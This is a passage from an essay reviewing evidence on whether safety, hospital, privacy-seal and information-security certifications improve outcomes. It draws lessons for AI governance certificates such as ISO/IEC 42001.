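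Dyreborg and colleagues point out that preparing for the certificate may have made workplaces safer, which would be a real effect of certification. But most of that improvement would have had to happen more than two years before certification. The margins of error are also wide enough that a modest further improvement afterwards is possible.

*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) analyses interviews with managers at 5,147 firms in Spain, 1,898 of them certified. Certified firms had 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and uncertified firms had 62, a difference that was not statistically significant. It became significant when the researchers adjusted for sector and size, but certification, sector and size together explained less than 5% of the variation between firms. Certified firms had more fatal accidents, but deaths were so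 rare that this is weak evidence about the standard.

In Spain, selection between industries ran in the opposite direction. About 45% of construction firms held the certificate, against 29% of organisations in public administration and education, although construction had eight times as many minor accidents per employee. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suggest that firms in dangerous industries are under more pressure to look responsible, and that many adopt the standard symbolically. Their data come from a single survey, so they could not follow firms before and after certification, and their explanation is an interpretation.

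Several differences could explain why the American result is better. The Danish study counted only accidents, while the American one also included illness. Danish certification also replaced some public oversight. *Interaction between OHS regulation and OHS certification in Denmark*, by Hendriksen, Jørgensen and Jørgensen, describes a 2001 law that exempted certified companies from the labour inspectorate's initial inspection. If this arrangement continued during the years of the Danish study, the study compared workplaces checked by private auditors with workplaces checked by government inspectors. If both kinds of inspection were equally effective, there would be no difference between the groups, even if both prevented accidents.

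The standard may also help some companies more than others. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 certified US manufacturers and found that safety improved more where operations were complex and so tightly linked that a fault in one step quickly affected the next. Many AI agents also work through complex, tightly linked steps, which gives some reason to hope that a management system would help their developers too.

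### Hospitals: accreditation and survival

US hospitals have to pass an inspection to treat patients under Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. They can pay a private accreditor, most often the Joint Commission, or have a state agency inspect them. ("Accreditation" here means approval of the hospital itself and not of a certification body.)

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that chose state inspection. It used records of 4.2 million admissions of older patients and adjusted for the patients' illnesses and for hospital features such as size and location.

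| Within 30 days | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% |

The researchers set a strict threshold for statistical significance because they were testing four outcomes, and only the difference in medical readmissions met it. Patients rated their experience slightly lower at accredited hospitals (3.2 out of five stars) than at the others (3.4). Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality.

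The result for deaths among medical patients is less clear than that conclusion suggests. If accreditation caused the 0.4 percentage point difference, it would save four lives per 1,000 patients, a large benefit. But selection is an equally plausible cause. About 73% of hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission had an intensive care unit, compared with 28% of state-inspected ones, and the researchers did not list intensive care among the features they adjusted for.

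The study also can't show whether inspection works, because every hospital in it had some form of inspection. State agencies visited every year without warning, while private accreditors had to come only once every three years. The findings suggest that paying for private accreditation brings little visible benefit over a standalone public system.

Pellegrini (2019), in a reply for the American College of Surgeons, objected that 135 of 170 published articles with a statistical analysis favoured accreditation or certification, and that studies should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. The second objection is stronger, because a count of articles gives weak and strong studies equal weight and journals may be more willing to publish positive results. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, similarly found 15 studies that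 reported better clinical outcomes, five that found no effect and none that found overall harm. But some of the positive studies compared hospitals by how closely they complied with the accreditor's standards, and a well-run hospital is likely to have both better compliance and fewer deaths.

A hospital's choice of accreditor seems to make little difference to patient safety outcomes. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compares hospitals under two US accreditors on 24 measures and finds a statistically significant difference in one, deaths from heart failure. With 24 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result.

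There is better evidence that the inspectors' presence matters. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined patients who happened to be admitted during Joint Commission inspections. According to Lam and colleagues, fewer of these patients died, and mortality then returned to its previous level. Hospital staff could evidently provide safer care, and did so while inspectors were present. This is one of the findings that come closest to showing decoupling directly.

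### Privacy seals: when the wrong companies apply

In the early 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether these sites were safer than others. He used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software automatically visited websites, gave each one a new email address to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed the programs on offer to check for spyware.

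Among roughly half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal (50 of 924) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of those without one.

Edelman derives a simple test for any certificate. It should raise a buyer's confidence only if good companies are more likely to hold it than bad ones:

P(certificate | trustworthy) > P(certificate | untrustworthy)

TRUSTe failed this test. About 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had its seal, and about 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones.

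Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites that collect email addresses or offer downloads. Such sites have more ways to fail and may also be more likely to want a seal, which could be an innocent explanation for the difference. Among these sites, the difference was smaller but still statistically significant.

His study has two weaknesses. He sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor tested for things that TRUSTe's privacy seal did not cover. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings. It called its process rigorous and reported that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and all the others had to make changes first. Those figures suggest that TRUSTe held applicants to some standard, but they don't show that the sites it approved were safe.

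TRUSTe's enforcement after approval was weak. Edelman cites a report that it revoked only two certifications in ten years. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. The US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual rechecks between 2006 and 2013. The final settlement prohibits the company from misrepresenting its certification process (FTC, 2015).

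A competing seal, BBBOnLine, did better than TRUSTe. Only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with the seven expected at the average rate for uncertified sites. The numbers are small, so the difference could be luck, but BBBOnLine also examined applicants more closely, while TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications and attracted few members, and it eventually stopped accepting new ones.

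TRUSTe's membership also got worse over time. In January 1998, none of its 28 certified sites was untrustworthy by Edelman's later measure. By January 2006, 3.4% of its 1,554 certified sites were. He suggests that respectable early members gave the seal a good name, which less respectable companies could then buy. This works as long as some users notice the change late or not at all.

### Information security: the closest relative, with the thinnest evidence

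ISO/IEC 27001, the management-system standard for information security, is more like ISO/IEC 42001 than any other scheme discussed here, and both require a Statement of Applicability. Evidence that organisations certified to ISO/IEC 27001 have fewer breaches would therefore be especially relevant to AI, but it is hard to find.

Sokol and Wang (2023) review other research on breaches, covering threats, disclosures, impacts and responses. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) investigates whether investors react when a company earns ISO/IEC 27001 or Cyber Essentials, a British security certificate. A rise in the share price would show that investors value the certificate, perhaps because it helps the company win contracts, but it would not show that the company's data are safer.

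A thesis by Pandey comes closer to the question by comparing certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major breaches. It identifies access control, day-to-day security operations and supplier relations as the main areas for prevention, which could help a company decide where to spend money. But as in IBM's yearly study, every organisation in the comparison had suffered a breach, so the thesis can't establish whether certification makes a breach less likely.

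Breaches are harder to count than injuries because a company may never discover that somebody copied its customer records. As with AI failures, more careful companies probably discover more breaches. Insurance claims would be a better measure, since a large loss is hard to overlook.

### What separates the better results from the worse

Certificates seem to do more good when their criteria are closely connected to the outcome. A safety standard requires a company to look for the hazards that cause injuries. Hospital inspectors look mainly at structures and processes, but a patient's survival also depends on many things they do not examine. TRUSTe had no rule against some of the behaviour that SiteAdvisor penalised. But a close connection is not enough, since the Danish and Spanish studies examined the same safety standard as the American one and found much less benefit.

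Strict entry requirements also appear to help. The best evidence is the contrast between the two privacy seals, because Edelman tested both with the same software.

The evidence is strongest for inspection of actual practice. Hospital deaths fell while inspectors were present, and ISHN's *Study* (2012) reports California research that found government safety inspections protect workers without destroying jobs. The case of pollution auditors in Gujarat showed that honest inspection also needs the right incentives.

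The evidence on sanctions is less clear. TRUSTe hardly ever punished anyone, and sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. US hospitals that fail inspection can lose their Medicare income, yet accredited hospitals did little better than state-inspected ones. Both groups face this penalty, so comparing them can't show what effect it has.

These lessons are plausible but unproven, because the fields differ in too many ways for a handful of studies to isolate the effect of any one condition.

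### How far AI governance certificates meet these conditions

AI compares worst with other fields on how well outcomes can be measured. Employers in many countries must by law record work injuries, while AI experts still disagree about what counts as an incident. The problem is smaller for a single type of product. Missed tumours and wrongful loan refusals can be counted, and a certificate for a tumour-detection or lending system could require the company to report these errors in a standard form.

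Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter than TRUSTe's was, because an outside auditor has to examine both documents and practice. But the company decides which products the certificate covers and how much risk is acceptable, so a determined applicant can make the test easier. TRUSTe's history also suggests that early results may mislead, because the first companies to earn an AI certificate may be unusually careful. If large customers then start to demand the certificate, less careful companies will have a strong reason to seek out the most lenient certifier.

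Auditors of AI management systems do inspect practice, but usually on a visit arranged in advance and only for a sample of cases. The hospital result suggests that people may behave unusually well during these visits. AI has an advantage here because many systems automatically log what they do. An auditor who visits the bank in June can check how long reviewers spent on loan refusals on an ordinary day in March. For this check to be reliable, the auditor must choose the dates and the bank must be unable to edit the logs.

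Buyers could ask a certifier how many applicants it has refused and how many certificates it has withdrawn, to judge how real the threat of losing an AI certificate is. Very low numbers might mean that its clients are excellent, but they could also mean that it enforces its standards weakly, as TRUSTe did.

AI products can change quickly, so an audit of them may go out of date sooner than one in most of the other fields. A warehouse usually has much the same forklifts and shelves from one year to the next, so a safety inspection stays informative for some time. An AI vendor may replace the model behind its product between two yearly audits. The software studies are somewhat reassuring because a mature process improved a series of different products, but those products were not built on another company's model, where an update could change how they behaved.

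Research is also slow. The American safety study covered certificates up to 2016 and appeared in 2024, when ISO 45001 had already replaced OHSAS 18001. An AI certification study that took as long would describe systems no longer in use. Research on AI certificates could go faster if researchers had the data from the start. For the American study, certification bodies supplied their records, and a government agency had already been counting injuries at certified and uncertified workplaces. AI certifiers could start asking each applicant for error and incident figures from the two years before certification, and regulators could collect the same figures from companies that never apply.
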